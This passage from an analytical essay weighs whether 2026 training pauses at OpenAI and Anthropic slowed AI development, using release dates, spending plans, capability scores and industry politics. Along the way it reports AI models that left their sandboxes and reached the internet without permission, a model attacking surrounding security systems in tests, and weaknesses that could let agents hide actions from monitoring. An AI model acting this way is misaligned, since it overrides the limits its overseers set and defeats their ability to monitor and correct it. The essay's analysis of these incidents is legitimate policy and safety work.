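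Still, OpenAI reacted more broadly to a small escape in September than to the much more serious break-in of July. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026) reports that the company said it would stop nearly all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Public attention may have made managers more cautious. But they had also written stricter rules in August, under which teams are expected to halt an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false. A company following those rules would stop more often even without public attention.

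Governments may also have contributed. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities. Both companies so knew that the government could hold up a product, and a voluntary pause might persuade officials that further intervention was unnecessary.

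Google would be a useful comparison, because its employees signed the letter and it faced the same publicity. It does not appear to have announced a training pause in those months. If it had no comparable accident, this supports the view that accidents matter more than letters or headlines. But it might equally have had an accident and kept it secret. The internal messages in which managers at OpenAI and Anthropic decided on each pause would be better evidence, particularly if they show what the managers expected to happen without one.

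### Whether development became slower

OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. If the company had made no progress on those days and changed nothing else, it would have lost about 7% of a year's progress. The actual loss was probably lower, because smaller training runs continued during the first pause and researchers could plan experiments during both.

Releases did not become noticeably less frequent. The dates below come from OpenAI's list of releases and the reports already mentioned. They exclude image generators and wider releases of existing models.

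| OpenAI model | Release in 2026 | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September | 19 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 7 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 26 October | 27 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November | 22 |

The longest gap covers most of October, when OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1 Astra. But with only four gaps, a difference of a few days could easily be chance. Anthropic became slightly quicker at releasing its Fable models. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days after publishing its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June. It released Fable 5.2 69 days later, on 9 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). However, each company decides what counts as a new version, so a series of small updates can look like rapid progress.

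Companies also keep releasing models for a while after training stops, because they can sell those already trained. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna two days into its second pause. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes them as faster and cheaper models, trained with methods similar to those behind Astra. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) records more than 20 announcements at its developer conference a week later. A short pause in training therefore costs a company little revenue at first, which makes it easier to accept than a delay in selling a finished model.

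Spending plans show no slowdown either. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. Amazon and Alphabet raised their plans in July, the month the accidents became public. But companies order chips and begin building data centres long before they use them, and they need much of this capacity to serve customers, so they could slow the training of new models for months without cancelling an order.

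The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores on many tests into one measure of AI capability. In *GPT-6 Astra*, Epoch AI (September 2026) gives Astra a score of 167, compared with 150 for GPT-5, the leading model of August 2025. The best available model therefore improved by about 16 points a year, slightly faster than the 14 points a year Epoch finds since September 2024.

The index could not yet have shown whether the pauses had an effect. It measures released models, and OpenAI had already trained Astra well enough to test its hacking abilities by early August. The models most affected by the pauses would come later. Even then, 25 lost days at 16 points a year would lower the score by only about one point, and Epoch's tables have differed by almost half a point for the same model. Delays would also have to be compared with how fast the companies would otherwise have gone. If AI was speeding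 up their research, the score could rise steadily even if the companies were holding back somewhat.

Measures of daily work change sooner. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI ran more experiments per researcher in mid-August, around the time of the first pause, than at any time since it began counting them. OpenAI reported that by then its median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day on AI agents. These figures show that the company as a whole had not stopped working. They do not prove that research on capabilities was going faster, because researchers may have run several small experiments when they could not run one large one, or may have been testing safeguards.

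New precautions may slow OpenAI more than the pauses did. The company estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. If it has a fixed amount of computing power for both, it can do about 17% less of the monitored work. Over a year, that equals losing about 61 days of this work, compared with 25 days of pauses. This applies only to work monitored in this way, and OpenAI can buy more chips to make up the difference.

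The best test of a slowdown would be weekly figures for the computing power each laboratory uses to train more capable models. The figures would need to cover the weeks before each accident and the weeks after each pause, because a company that stops for two weeks could then work twice as fast and make up the lost time. Independent evaluators inside the companies could collect these figures without publishing details of the training.

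### What the pauses achieved

A pause is useful mainly for what people do during it. Anthropic repaired faulty training tasks, and both Anthropic and OpenAI improved the barriers between their models and the internet. OpenAI also said it had made Astra better behaved. In tests where models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack 56% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests itself and turned off the safeguards that normally protect the models it sells.

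But 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, another model reached the internet without permission, so the work done during the first pause had not been enough. In October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its product safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the repairs.

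Companies can also use results like GPT-6.1 Astra's to argue for building the next model. According to Nolan, executives at both companies have claimed that more powerful models tend to follow users' intentions better, though the consequences can be worse when they don't. If that is right, building a more capable model may be a way to fix bad behavior. Astra is evidence against relying on this, since it reportedly failed to stay within its limits even though it came after a model that OpenAI had called its best behaved.

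### Trapped companies or protected incumbents

Anthropic says that a company can pace its own work alone, but that pacing the whole field requires coordination between industry and government. This matches how the companies behaved in 2026, when they stopped for days or weeks to fix faults that threatened their own operations and asked for outside help with any longer pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported a growing belief among industry leaders that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no laboratory could risk starting one alone.

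The best evidence that the companies are sincere is what they have sacrificed. OpenAI says its new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it held back a major model while preparing to sell shares to the public. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved the problems of controlling and monitoring AI well enough to keep growing at maximum speed for much longer. He was criticising OpenAI's plans as well as its competitors'. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) had just reported that OpenAI's president thought Astra might be AGI.

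If the companies are trapped in this way, they should welcome rules that bind all of them. Their record is mixed. OpenAI says companies should have to publish their progress towards AI that improves itself. But Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. A company might sincerely want a national rule and oppose a different one in each state, or it might favor regulation in principle more than any particular law.

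The more suspicious explanation is that the leading companies want rules to keep competitors out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A $100 million safety audit would take 0.3% of the $33 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for the first nine months of 2026, but it could exceed a new laboratory's entire revenue. If the government also required a licence to train powerful models, the companies that already had one would face fewer competitors.

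However, whether pacing protects incumbents depends on how it works. A licensing requirement keeps newcomers out, while a speed limit at the frontier mainly restrains the companies that have reached it. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader waits while the firm behind races to catch up, so the leader loses part of its lead. Smaller companies could benefit from a speed limit that did not apply to them until they came close to the frontier.

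A simple division between leaders defending their position and outsiders trying to enter does not explain the chief executives' views on slowing down. Amodei called for pacing although Anthropic's models were among the strongest. Musk and Zuckerberg both ran companies that were behind, but Musk agreed with Amodei, while Zuckerberg saw no need for a general slowdown. Each may have had other commercial reasons for his view.

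Both explanations can be true of the same company. An executive may fear a catastrophe and still prefer the regulation that hurts competitors most. The companies' detailed proposals would be better evidence of their motives than their public letters. If a company supported a speed limit that applied first to the largest laboratories, exempted small ones and was enforced by outside inspectors, it would be hard to argue that the company was trying to keep newcomers out. Fear of AI would not easily explain lobbying for expensive licences while opposing inspections.
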